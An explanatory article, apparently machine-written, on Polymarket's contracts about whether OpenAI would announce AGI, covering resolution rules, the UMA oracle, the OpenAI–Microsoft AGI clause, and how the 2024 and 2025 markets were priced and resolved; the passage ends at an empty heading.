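# Polymarket's markets on whether OpenAI would announce AGI, and how they resolved

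## What the markets asked, how they settle, and the AGI clause with Microsoft

Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts on future events, has run three contracts on whether OpenAI would announce that it had created artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI as capable as people across most tasks. The first two, with deadlines at the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, resolved No. The third opened in October 2025 with a deadline of December 31, 2026, and was still open when last reported. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", but the contract's wording doesn't make clear whether that remark counts as an announcement.

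For much of this period, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest corporate backer, tied some of Microsoft's rights to the arrival of AGI. An announcement could therefore have legal consequences, so traders had to consider what OpenAI stood to gain or lose by making one.

### Yes and No shares

In each contract, a Yes share pays $1 if the market resolves Yes and nothing otherwise, and a No share does the reverse. The exchange issues new shares in pairs. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues explain in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* that when one user bids for Yes and another for No at prices that add up to $1, the exchange locks up that dollar and gives each user one share.

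ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) recorded a price of 12 cents for Yes on the third contract on June 3, 2026. At that price, a buyer pays $12 for 100 Yes shares and another trader pays $88 for 100 No shares. If OpenAI makes its announcement in time, the Yes holder collects $100, a profit of $88. Otherwise the No holder collects the $100, a profit of $12. Both can also sell before the deadline. If a rumor pushes Yes to 30 cents, the first buyer can sell for $30 and keep the $18 gain, whatever OpenAI does later. Polymarket has no stake in the answer, because winnings come from money that traders have already put in. In *SoK*, a survey of blockchain prediction markets, Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) name the free trading of identical shares as the key difference from a bookmaker's bets. They count having the money for winnings put up in advance as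 another important difference, since a bookmaker only promises to pay.

People read the price as a probability because 12 cents is a fair price for a Yes share only if the chance of Yes is 12%. A trader who thinks the chance is 20% expects the share to return 20 cents on average and should buy it. A trader who thinks the chance is 5% should buy a No share for 88 cents, since they expect it to return 95 cents on average. These trades push the price toward a level where demand for Yes and No shares balances.

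The reading is approximate. A No buyer in June had to tie up 88 cents for seven months to earn 12, and even someone certain that OpenAI would say nothing might have had a better use for the money. This tends to leave long shots slightly overpriced. The price also measures the chance that the market *resolves* Yes, which includes the chance that OpenAI says something ambiguous and the people who settle the market accept it.

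### The announcement rule

Users can suggest markets, but Polymarket decides which ones open. Accrue's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?* preserves the 2024 contract's rule, which matches the third contract's word for word except for the year. Each market resolves Yes if OpenAI, or "an official representative" speaking for it, "announces that it has created" an AGI by December 31, Eastern Time. Otherwise it resolves No.

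The rule does not list OpenAI's official representatives. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, qualifies on any ordinary reading, as do Brockman, a company spokesperson and a post on OpenAI's website. A researcher writing on a personal account is a much weaker case. A board member speaking informally at a conference, or a lawyer arguing for the company in court, falls in between. Microsoft is a large shareholder but does not speak for OpenAI.

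The word "announces" does not require a formal step such as a press release or a board vote, so a sentence in an interview could be enough. But it suggests a public statement presented as fact, so a joke or a leaked internal memo fits poorly.

"Has created" is narrower. The tense rules out forecasts and claims to know how to build AGI. "It" refers to OpenAI, so a remark that AGI now exists somewhere in the world, or that the industry has entered a new phase, does not qualify if the rule is read literally. Most of the statements that traders have argued over are borderline under this wording.

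The rule's primary source is official information from OpenAI or its representative, but "a consensus of credible reporting will also be used". The two would usually agree, since reporters would be quoting the company. They could conflict if headlines declared that OpenAI had claimed AGI while its press office insisted that an executive had been speaking loosely. "Primary" suggests that the company's statement should prevail, but the rule does not make this explicit. ClearMarket, which grades contracts on how clearly they resolve, gave this one a C and flagged the lack of a tiebreaker between sources.

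The rule also doesn't define AGI. OpenAI's best-known definition, in its charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could be smarter than most people in conversation and still not meet the charter's definition, which requires it to do most jobs better than people and to work without supervision. The market doesn't require a system to meet either definition. It depends on what OpenAI says, so capability matters only to the extent that it makes OpenAI more likely to announce AGI. If OpenAI sold a system that did most office work but avoided the word AGI, the market would resolve No, whereas the literal rule would point to Yes if OpenAI claimed AGI for a system that outside experts thought ordinary.

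Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a listing for a similar contract, has a more precise rule than Polymarket's. It requires an explicit statement that a company has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI, and it specifically excludes claims of "AGI-like" or "AGI-level" systems. Polymarket's rule has no such exclusions, so whoever settles the market has to decide whether such a claim counts as announcing AGI.

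### How a market settles

Polymarket leaves that decision to UMA, a separate blockchain protocol. UMA runs an "optimistic oracle", a service that supplies facts about the world to blockchain programs and accepts an answer as true unless somebody objects. Polymarket's documentation describes the steps.

1. A proposer picks Yes or No and posts a bond, typically $750. A correct proposal that nobody disputes earns the bond back plus a reward. A wrong or premature one forfeits the bond.
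2. For two hours anyone may dispute the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the market resolves as proposed.
3. A first dispute opens a fresh round with a new proposal. Only a second dispute sends the question to a vote.
4. Before the vote the two sides have 24 to 48 hours to post evidence in UMA's channels on Discord, a chat service. Holders of the UMA token then vote over about 48 hours. A market that goes the whole way takes four to six days.
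5. Trading stops, and holders of the winning shares redeem them for $1 each.

In an announcement market, the penalty for proposing too early affects Yes and No differently. Someone can propose Yes within minutes of an executive's remark, but proposing No is safe only after the deadline. If nobody risks a bond on a borderline remark made in spring, traders may have to wait until winter to learn whether it counts.

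According to Polymarket's documentation, anyone can propose an outcome, but ClearMarket lists the third contract under "Whitelisted Proposers", meaning an approved group. An audit by OpenZeppelin, a blockchain security firm, describes a managed version of the oracle in which an authorized party closes undisputed requests. Disputes in that version still go to the token holders.

Polymarket can publish "Additional context" on a market after trading has begun. Voters should consider the note, but it cannot change the basic intent of the question. Because the rule on what counts as announcing AGI is so loose, a single note on whether a particular remark qualifies could decide the outcome.

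The vote has drawn the most criticism. Voters submit hidden ballots, then reveal them, and those who voted "incorrectly" lose some of their tokens. The protocol has no independent record of the truth, so in practice it treats the winning answer as correct. Rahman and colleagues point out that a rational voter therefore tries to match the majority, whatever the facts. Economists call this a Keynesian beauty contest, after John Maynard Keynes's example of a newspaper competition in which readers win by guessing which faces other readers will choose. This does little harm when the truth is obvious, because voters can expect each other to choose it, but it is more worrying when the facts are unclear and a few large holders make their view known early. Rahman and colleagues found that the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of votes and the largest 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to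 decide a vote.

One disputed market was on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed over whether that was a suit. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) report in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* that the market drew more than $200 million of trading, and that users proposed and disputed both answers before the token holders chose No. Losing traders complained of centralized power and subjective interpretation. Hart Lambur, UMA's co-founder, rejected the charge of manipulation.

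Defenders of the system can reply that very few markets are disputed, let alone put to a vote. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that about 1.5% of UMA proposals are disputed. Wen and colleagues found 558 disputes among the 140,582 events in Polymarket's October 2025 data, or about 0.4%, though some of those events were still open and could still be disputed. They also gave 259 disputed and settled markets to five large language models and told them to use only information from before the vote. The models agreed with the token holders in 71% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. This is some evidence that the votes usually match the answer an outside reader would give.

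The low dispute rate is less reassuring for the AGI contracts. It mostly reflects the many questions with plain answers, such as who won a match, and "did OpenAI announce AGI?" may not have one. Wen and colleagues also found that models did barely better than chance at predicting disputes from the rules alone, and concluded that disputes arise mainly from events outside the text. A vague rule can cause no trouble for a year, until somebody makes an ambiguous statement. Buying enough tokens to control the vote seems less of a danger here, since the sums at stake are small (the whole 2024 contract saw about $907,000 of trading) and would hardly repay the cost.

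### The AGI clause

The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft also used the term AGI, but for a different purpose. On July 22, 2019, when Microsoft invested in the company, OpenAI wrote that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from that statement through OpenAI's later web pages. The 2019 contract became public years later as an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's future. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (Techyes, 2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter.

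According to a passage on OpenAI's website, which Fortune (2024) quoted that July, "the board determines when we've attained AGI", and such a system was excluded from Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms. On paper this made a declaration very attractive, because OpenAI's board could use it to put the company's most valuable technology out of its main investor's reach. But OpenAI relied on Microsoft's money and computers, and a declaration that Microsoft thought premature would probably have ended in court, so the clause was more useful as a threat.

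In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a much harder test for AGI the year before. Willison relates that documents OpenAI gave to investors put AGI at the point where its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The agreement made declaring AGI far less attractive, because a declaration that failed the profit test would not have freed OpenAI from any obligation to Microsoft. It was in force throughout the 2024 market, but for most of the year traders could see only the simpler version on the public web page, which made a declaration look more attractive.

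A dispute between OpenAI and Microsoft suggests that a board declaration of AGI still had force despite the profit test, at least as a bargaining tool, while the 2025 market was trading. In June 2025 The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft was holding up OpenAI's plan to restructure its for-profit arm because it wanted the AGI clause removed. Futurism, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, described Altman as believing that OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as skeptical that anyone could reach it. The companies would have had little reason to fight over the clause if only $100 billion in profit could trigger it.

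Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI (2025) jointly announced new terms on October 28, 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run through 2032 and cover systems built after AGI. A verified declaration would still have ended the share of revenue that OpenAI paid to Microsoft, reportedly about 20%, and Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its Azure cloud. If it came before 2030, it would also have ended Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods. OpenAI therefore had less to gain from declaring AGI than before, and could no longer secure those gains without the panel's agreement. A declaration that the panel rejected would have gained OpenAI nothing and embarrassed it. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*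 noted that it remained unclear how the panel would work and what definition it would use.

The third Polymarket contract opened that same month, and its rule did not involve the expert panel. A formal declaration to Microsoft would have met the rule as soon as it became public, even if the experts later rejected the declaration. An executive's offhand claim on a podcast might also have met the rule, without starting any contractual process. The panel therefore did not directly protect traders against an early Yes, though it could still matter indirectly by giving OpenAI's lawyers a reason to keep executives from making careless claims.

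On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Their amended agreement of April 27 apparently removed both. According to matching posts by OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft, OpenAI will pay its revenue share through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a license through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Neither post mentions AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was no longer in force, and Fortune (2026) and The Decoder reported the same.

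This removed the last known contractual reward for declaring AGI, so OpenAI had almost no incentive left to make the formal declaration that Microsoft had worried about for years. It also made the kind of remark that Polymarket's rule might accept less risky, because a loose claim could no longer set off a dispute over revenue or research rights. Brockman made such a remark five months later.

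## The 2024 market

Polymarket opened its first market on whether OpenAI would announce AGI on December 30, 2023. OpenAI made no such announcement, and the market resolved No on December 31, 2024. Accrue puts the volume at about $907,000. Struct, a site that publishes Polymarket's trading records, puts it at $1 million, from 12,023 transactions by 3,032 traders. Either figure averages roughly $80 a transaction, so most bets were small. The market's successor drew far less volume, $358,000 according to Struct.

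### The surviving prices

Dated prices from 2024 are scarce. The best one comes from a question on Manifold, a play-money forecasting site, titled *When will a real money prediction market about OpenAI announcing AGI*. According to its description, Polymarket's contract and a similar one on Kalshi, a US exchange, were both at about 10% when the question was created. The question was online by September 20, 2024, so the price dates from the contract's first nine months. It is probably from early in that period, because the description mentions only "thousands of dollars in volume", and the Polymarket contract finished the year with close to a million.

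The only other prices are from the end of the market, when the last trades Struct lists went through at 0.1 cents for Yes and 99.9 cents for No. Polymarket's smallest price step is 0.1 cents, so Yes could not trade any lower. One late buyer paid $427 for No shares to make a profit of 43 cents. Another spent 24 cents on 239 Yes shares.

The 10-cent and 0.1-cent prices don't show how Yes moved between them. It may have fallen steadily as the deadline approached, or it may have jumped to 30 cents in November and then dropped sharply.

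### Statements that traders had to judge

Other Polymarket contracts of the time had stricter wording. One 2024 contract, on whether OpenAI would announce GPT-5, its next major model, accepted only official public communications, according to the rule preserved on Struct. Unlike the AGI contract, it specified that interviews by board members or employees, "including Sam Altman", would not be enough.

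Elon Musk made the year's first prominent claim that OpenAI already had AGI. On February 29 he sued Altman, Brockman and the company in a California court, arguing among other things that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's license. OpenAI disputed the claim, and Musk, who had left its board in 2018, could not speak for the company. Even a ruling in his favor would not have met the announcement rule, which required a statement from OpenAI.

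If anything, the suit made a Yes less likely, because an executive who said that OpenAI had built AGI would have given Musk evidence. A trader commenting on Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at or claim to have AGI by 2025 end?* guessed that OpenAI had hinted at AGI to please investors, then had to start denying it for legal reasons. Musk dropped the case in June and brought a new one in federal court in August.

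In a November interview with Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, Altman named AGI when asked what he was looking forward to in 2025. At a New York Times conference on December 4, he said that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and would matter much less. Both were forecasts, so neither met the rule's "has created" wording. They were better evidence about the 2025 contract than about this one, since expecting AGI next year implies that it isn't here yet.

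Two days after the conference, Vahid Kazemi, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote on X that in his opinion the company had already achieved AGI, and that its o1 model made this clearer. He argued that its systems were better than most people at most tasks, though not better than everyone at everything. His post came closer to the wording of the rule than anything else said in 2024, because it was in the past tense and was about OpenAI's own work. It didn't satisfy the rule because Kazemi was giving his own opinion on a personal account, and OpenAI didn't adopt it. A Yes holder could have argued that any employee represents the company, but that reading would make the word "official" redundant.

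On December 20, with 11 days left, OpenAI previewed a model, o3. It scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, within the benchmark's computing budget, and 87.5% with far more computing power. OpenAI itself announced the results on its own livestream, but it was announcing test scores, not AGI. The benchmark's creator, François Chollet, wrote that passing the test did not amount to AGI and that he did not think o3 had reached it.

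The o3 announcement gave Yes holders a much weaker case on Polymarket than on Manifold, where the rule was looser. The question there was whether OpenAI would *hint* at AGI or claim it by the end of 2025, and one user thought the o3 event "might count".

No dated price sits close enough to any of these events to show whether traders reacted.

### The winning and losing wallets

PolyCoach, a site that ranks Polymarket accounts by profit, lists the accounts that gained and lost the most on the 2024 contract. The biggest winner made $47,000 on No. The biggest loser bought $31,000 of Yes shares in seven trades and lost all of it. Other large Yes buyers got some of their money back by selling before the contract ended. For example, one account that traded $29,000 lost $16,000.

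The winners' figures give some indirect evidence about prices. Suppose that a wallet spent all the money it traded on No shares and kept them until they paid $1 each. The biggest winner would then have turned $114,000 into $161,000, which means 161,000 shares at an average of 71 cents. If part of the $114,000 came from selling shares, the wallet spent less to make the same profit, and its average purchase price must have been lower still. The same sum for all five of the top wallets gives these ceilings:

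| Wallet | Money traded | Profit | Highest average price paid for No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0x209c | $114,000 | $47,000 | 71 cents |
| 0xa2bb | $45,000 | $25,000 | 64 cents |
| 0xF969 | $65,000 | $14,000 | 82 cents |
| 0x9cfD | $8,000 | $8,000 | 50 cents |
| 0x0b64 | $124,000 | $5,000 | 96 cents |

Taken at face value, the figures imply that four of the five wallets paid well under 90 cents for No shares, so Yes must at times have traded far above 10 cents. Those purchases don't fit the recorded price, since $114,000 of No shares bought at 90 cents would have earned less than $13,000. But the 10% figure describes a single moment, and the price could have been much higher in another month. According to PolyCoach, the biggest winner held for 59 days and the next two for 87 and 86. If they held until the resolution, all three began buying in October or early November. However, PolyCoach gives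 no purchase dates, so the wallets could have bought and sold in the spring instead.

The wallet figures could also have arisen without a high Yes price. A trader can lock up $1 to create a Yes and a No share, sell the Yes for 10 cents and keep the No. The No share has then cost 90 cents, but a list of trades shows only the 10-cent sale, followed by a 10-cent profit. The wallet that traded $8,000 and made $8,000 fits this pattern exactly. PolyCoach computed its figures from completed trades, and Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) warn in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* that such data miss some of the ways shares enter and leave a wallet. It is reasonable to infer that some No buyers paid well below 90 cents, but the wallet figures don't prove it.

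### The cost of tied-up money

Even a reliable Yes price of 10 cents would not have meant a 10% chance, because a No share bought at the start of 2024 paid nothing until the end of the year. At an interest rate of 5%, a dollar due in a year is worth 1/1.05, or 95.2 cents, today. Someone certain that OpenAI would not announce AGI should therefore have paid no more than that for No. A Yes and a No share together are always worth $1, so the matching price for Yes was 4.8 cents. Yes would stay at that price only if optimists, or people hoping to resell on a rumor, bought it, but skeptics had no financial reason to push it down to zero.

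The same reasoning applies to other prices. A No share is worth (1 − q)/(1 + r)^t, where q is the chance of Yes, r is the interest rate and t is the number of years until the deadline. With a No share at 90 cents and r at 5%, the chance of Yes depends on the date of the 10-cent price, which is missing. It is about 5.5% if the price dates from the start of January and 8.8% if it dates from September 20.

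Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, treat every Polymarket price as a probability multiplied by a discount for the wait. Their example is a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. No traded at around 96 cents for months, though few people would put the chance of his return at 4%. To measure the discount, they collected markets lasting at least two weeks in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for seven straight days, and dropped those that later reversed sharply. They then estimated the return traders demanded from the highest prices at each distance from settlement. It averaged between 3.1% and 6.9% a year, depending on how narrowly they defined the highest prices. At those rates, a Yes share in an impossible event would trade at 3 to 6.4 cents a year before settlement. Some of the outcomes may still have been in doubt, which Gebele and Matthes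 accept would make their estimates too high.

Yes buyers tie up money too, but much less of it. At a price of 10 cents, a trader who thinks Yes is 2 cents too cheap can expect to make 20% on the money. A trader who thinks Yes is 2 cents too expensive must spend 90 cents on No to make the same 2 cents, a return of 2.2%, which is less than a savings account would earn. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) traces this argument to the economist Werner Antweiler. The argument implies that distant deadlines push prices toward 50 cents.

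The size of the effect in practice is much less settled. Maresca cites a study of 1,787 markets on Intrade, an older exchange, in which Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. In Maresca's own simulation, with language models as traders, moving the deadline from four days away to two years away added a bias of only 0.72 points. The simulation has the advantage that traders had the same information at both distances, whereas in real markets a distant event is also harder to predict. But language models tend to trade more rationally than people, so they may not have made some of the mistakes that distort real prices.

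Kalshi has paid interest on at least some open positions since October 2024, and Polymarket since September 2025. Neither paid interest when the Manifold question listed both at 10%. The lack of interest would have pushed both prices up, so their agreement is weaker support for that number than it seems.

### Do traders overpay for long shots?

Tied-up money is one possible cause of the favorite–longshot bias, a much older betting pattern in which bets on unlikely outcomes return less on average than bets on likely ones. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe looked for it in 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. For each purchase, they calculated what the buyer would have made by holding the share until the market resolved.

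Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, but a few very large markets weigh heavily in that total, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%. With every market weighted equally, the loss was 6.3%, which is clearly different from zero. When related markets, such as those for each candidate in an election, were grouped and each group was weighted equally, long shots gained 4.1%. The losses were concentrated in groups that had many markets or attracted the most money, so the average group showed no overpricing.

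Technology markets, the closest match for the AGI contract, looked worse for buyers. Long shots there lost about 21% when each market counted equally and 19% per dollar spent, though the second figure is again too uncertain to rule out zero. A 20% loss means a 9-cent share was worth about 7.2 cents, so its price overstated the probability by less than two percentage points. Subtracting the interest correction as well would be wrong, because the measured loss already includes any effect of tied-up money.

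The two Polymarket studies differ on how much of the bias tied-up money explains. In some events with several possible answers, traders can convert a set of No shares partly into cash, so betting against long shots ties up less money. Gebele and Matthes found that nearly certain No shares trade closer to $1 in these events, as their theory predicts. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that long-shot buyers lose no less in events that allow this conversion, which suggests that the bias also has other causes, such as a taste for lottery-like bets or a habit of overestimating small chances. Both studies can be right, since Gebele and Matthes examined the highest prices for nearly certain shares, while Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe examined the average result of all cheap purchases. The AGI contract was a single yes-or-no market, so its No buyers could not convert their shares this way.

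Felix Reichenbach and Martin Walther, who studied Polymarket, see practical value in its prices for investors, according to Investment Officer. The evidence supports reading a 10-cent price on the AGI contract as a chance somewhat below 10%, perhaps 5% to 9%.

### Scoring the forecast

The usual measure of a probability forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

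OpenAI made no announcement, so the 10% price scores (0.10 − 0)², or 0.01. The closing price of 0.1% scores 0.000001, but getting that right took no skill with the year almost over. Had OpenAI announced AGI, the 10% price would have scored 0.81.

Gebele and Matthes report average scores of 0.107 for Polymarket prices more than 180 days from settlement and 0.032 for those in the last 30 days. The AGI contract's 0.01 is lower than both, but those averages include markets where the unlikely outcome happened. If the true chance of an announcement had been exactly 10%, a forecast of 10% would score 0.01 nine times out of ten and 0.81 the tenth time, for an average of 0.09. When a single market resolves No, whoever gave the lowest probability gets the best score, whether or not they had good reasons for it. On the 2024 contract, a forecast of 2% would have scored 0.0004, and a forecast of 0% would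 have scored 0.

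## The 2025 market

Polymarket's 2025 contract kept the announcement rule and moved the deadline to December 31, 2025. It resolved No. According to Struct, 1,000 traders made 5,290 transactions, for a total volume of $358,000. The 2024 contract had about three times as many traders.

Interest in the question fell less than those figures suggest. Besides its three year-end contracts, Polymarket ran a shorter one with the same rule and a deadline of June 30, 2025. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before July* lists its volume as $273,000, from 422 traders. Trading in the two 2025 contracts came to about $631,000, roughly two-thirds of the 2024 total.

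An announcement by June would have paid Yes holders in both contracts, so the December Yes should never have cost less than the June Yes. If the June Yes cost 8 cents and the December Yes 6, a trader could buy the December Yes and the June No, which would cost 92 cents, for a total of 98 cents. The December share would pay $1 if the announcement came by June, the June share would pay $1 if no announcement came all year, and both would pay if it came in the second half. Trades like this keep the December price at or above the June price, and the gap between them is roughly the price of a bet on an announcement in the second half of the year.

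We found no dated price for either contract from before its final trades, so we can't calculate that gap. We also couldn't find when the year-end contract opened or the exact date it settled. Struct lists trades but not oracle proposals, so its pages would not show whether anyone disputed the outcome.

Yes shares in the year-end contract last traded at 0.1 cents. One account sold 5,923 Yes shares for less than $6. Another sold 2,250 No shares at 99.9 cents, giving up $2.25 to get its money before the settlement. In the June contract, Yes shares traded between 0.1 and 0.8 cents near the end. One trader spent about $6 on 1,990 of them, which would have paid $1,990 if OpenAI had announced AGI before the deadline.

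### Altman's January statements

In early January 2025, Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He also thought the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, describes the rumors of a secret breakthrough that then spread on X. OpenAI employees had been posting teasers about new reasoning models. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI who did not speak for OpenAI, suggested that these models could produce training data for their successors, and that one of the next few might be able to automate AI research.

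On January 17, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, responded to the excitement by saying that plenty of research problems remained unsolved. Three days later Altman posted, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it." He told fans to cut their expectations by "100x".

Unlike Kazemi's post the month before, Altman's essay came from someone who could speak for OpenAI. But it didn't qualify as an announcement of AGI, because Altman claimed only that OpenAI knew how to build it, not that it had done so. His qualifier "as we have traditionally understood it" also left room to argue later about whether whatever OpenAI built was AGI.

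In his January 20 post, he said that OpenAI had not built AGI. This official denial made it very hard to read the essay as a veiled claim. But it described only the situation in January, and OpenAI still had more than eleven months to build something it considered AGI and announce it.

Even if OpenAI had built AGI, the market would not have resolved to Yes without a public claim by someone entitled to speak for the company. A trader on Manifold noted that a market could not really cover a system that OpenAI had built and kept secret.

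Suppose a trader in January gave OpenAI a 15% chance of building a system that year that it regarded as AGI, and a one-in-three chance of then announcing it before the deadline. Together, these give a 5% chance of Yes. Adding 1% for an announcement about a system that fell short gives a fair Yes price of 6 cents, before any discount for having money tied up in the contract. The essay was a reason to raise the 15%, and the denial was a reason to lower it a little. The denial was perhaps also a reason to lower the 1%, because Altman had corrected an exaggerated rumor.

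### GPT-5

The launch of GPT-5 in August was an obvious occasion for OpenAI to claim AGI. In Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?*, traders bet on whether the company would say at the model's release that it had achieved AGI. Press releases, blog posts and statements from key executives counted. The market resolved No on August 8.

Manifold's question about GPT-5 had stood at 9% on July 22, but it had only 12 traders and 288 mana (the site's play money) in trading volume, so a few people could have set that price on a whim. The question was also narrower than Polymarket's, because it covered one model at one moment. A Yes would almost certainly have satisfied Polymarket's announcement rule too. After a No, OpenAI would still have had nearly five months to claim AGI for a different system or change its mind about GPT-5.

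### Roose's prediction

Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, predicted with low confidence on the January 3 episode of the podcast *Hard Fork* that OpenAI would claim to have achieved AGI in 2025. A later Manifold market on the prediction, *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, would resolve Yes if the company or a top executive, "such as Sam Altman or Greg Brockman", made that claim.

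Naming the two men removed most of the doubt about who could speak for OpenAI. "Claims" is also easier to satisfy than "announces". An executive who mentioned in an interview that OpenAI had achieved AGI would have made a claim, but Polymarket traders could dispute whether it was an announcement.

One trader wrote in the comments that OpenAI reportedly needed $100 billion in profits before it could declare AGI, so a Yes was probably a few years away. Another replied that "they just have to claim it", which was the correct reading of the market's rule. The profit test, as Willison describes it, gave OpenAI less reason to claim AGI but did not stop an executive from using the term.

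The market's only recorded price move is undated. A single purchase of 500 mana lowered the chance of Yes from 23% to 15%, so the market was thin and neither number deserves much weight.

### Using the AGI clause as a test

The market on whether OpenAI would "hint at or claim" AGI by the end of 2025 was much busier. It had about 1,800 traders, more than Polymarket's contract, and a purchase of 750 mana in early 2025 moved it by only one point. Its price stood at these levels:

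| Date | Chance of Yes |
|---|---|
| November 29, 2024 | 30% |
| December 15, 2024 | 24% |
| January 17, 2025 | 33% |
| February 22, 2025 | 22% |
| July 2025 | 19% |

The market's creator used the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter and gave "hint at" a special meaning. OpenAI would count as hinting at AGI if it did something it had reserved for the arrival of AGI, such as withholding a leading model from Microsoft's license while the partnership otherwise continued. The creator explained on Manifold that a public claim would be easy to judge, and that the "hint" condition was meant to cover the case where OpenAI privately concluded it had AGI and acted on that without telling the public.

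This made the market partly a forecast of contract tactics. One trader complained that the rule allowed a Yes even if everyone agreed that OpenAI had no AGI and had only "tried to get out of a contract". Another sold 919 mana of No shares over the same wording and proposed measuring the problem with a second market, on whether at least ten companies would replace half their workers within a year of the release of whatever system triggered a Yes. If the original market traded at least 20 points higher, that would mean traders were mostly betting on what the creator would call a hint, not on a system that could do people's jobs. After the creator confirmed that only OpenAI's own definition mattered, the trader bought No again.

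The creator had promised to judge hints subjectively, but the creator's account was later deleted, which left the decision to Manifold's moderators. One trader wrote on Manifold in January that "right now we're betting on how some mod will interpret" the market. The moderator would have to guess what the creator had meant or how most traders had understood the rule, and whether knowing about the $100 billion test would have changed either. The trader asked how the market would resolve in two cases. Another user thought that a plain claim of AGI would mean Yes regardless of profits, and that $100 billion in profits without any action under the clause would mean No.

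Altman's January essay fell well short of Polymarket's rule, but a Manifold trader quoted it while buying 120 mana of Yes. Another user objected that AI agents are not AGI. They were arguing about how strongly OpenAI had to suggest AGI, a question that barely arose under Polymarket's wording, "has created".

The price fell by 11 points between January 17 and February 22. If the chance of a Yes had been spread evenly over the year, the passage of time alone would have lowered the price from 33% to about 30%. Altman's denial came between those dates and may explain part of the remaining drop, but traders had other news to consider. One commented that Stargate, a huge data-center project OpenAI announced in January, implied "a pretty slow timeline".

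By the same arithmetic, the July price looks high. An even spread starting from 22% in February would give 11% to 14% by July, depending on the day, but the market stood at 19%. June's reports that OpenAI and Microsoft were fighting over the AGI clause may have made traders think a Yes was more likely, since invoking the clause counted as a hint in the market. Slow trading could also have kept the price up. The dispute could affect the Polymarket outcome only if it led OpenAI to say publicly that it had created AGI.

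In October, new terms extended Microsoft's license to models built after AGI, so OpenAI could no longer meet the market's test by withholding a model from Microsoft. A moderator would have had to decide whether another step, such as asking the new expert panel to verify AGI, was close enough.

### Metaculus and the scores

The closest match to Polymarket's question was on Metaculus, a site where people submit probabilities instead of trading shares. On December 20, 2024, the user RyanBeck (2024) asked there, *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* The question also covered OpenAI's rivals, so a forecaster who took "claim" and "announce" to mean the same thing should have given it at least as high a probability as the Polymarket contract. The community forecast was 5% in October 2025, from 355 forecasters, and 1% in November.

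Those forecasts suggest that a Polymarket price much above 5 cents in October would have been hard to justify on probability alone, but they don't show what the price actually was. Metaculus also ran the question in a tournament for AI forecasting systems, where it resolved No. That supports the Polymarket result, because the Metaculus question should have resolved Yes if OpenAI had clearly claimed AGI at any point in the year.

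The only Polymarket price available to score is the final 0.1%. Its Brier score is 0.000001, the same as that of the 2024 contract's closing price, and it is no better evidence of foresight. The other questions that resolved No give more useful scores. The 9% forecast for GPT-5 scores 0.0081. Metaculus's October forecast scores 0.0025 if the main question resolved the same way as the tournament version, and its November forecast scores 0.0001.

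How Manifold resolved the "hint at or claim" market is unclear. If it resolved No, the Brier score would be 0.109 for its January price of 33% and 0.036 for its July price of 19%. If a moderator accepted some remark or contractual step as a hint, the July price would score 0.656, even though Polymarket's contract for the same year resolved No.

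## The "before 2027" market and OpenAI's "AGI era" statement

Polymarket opened its third contract on October 28, 2025, the day OpenAI and Microsoft announced their expert panel for verifying AGI. It used the same announcement rule as its predecessors but had far less trading. By June 11, 2026, Struct counted $78,000 of volume from 504 traders, less than a quarter of the 2025 contract's final total.

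### Prices before September

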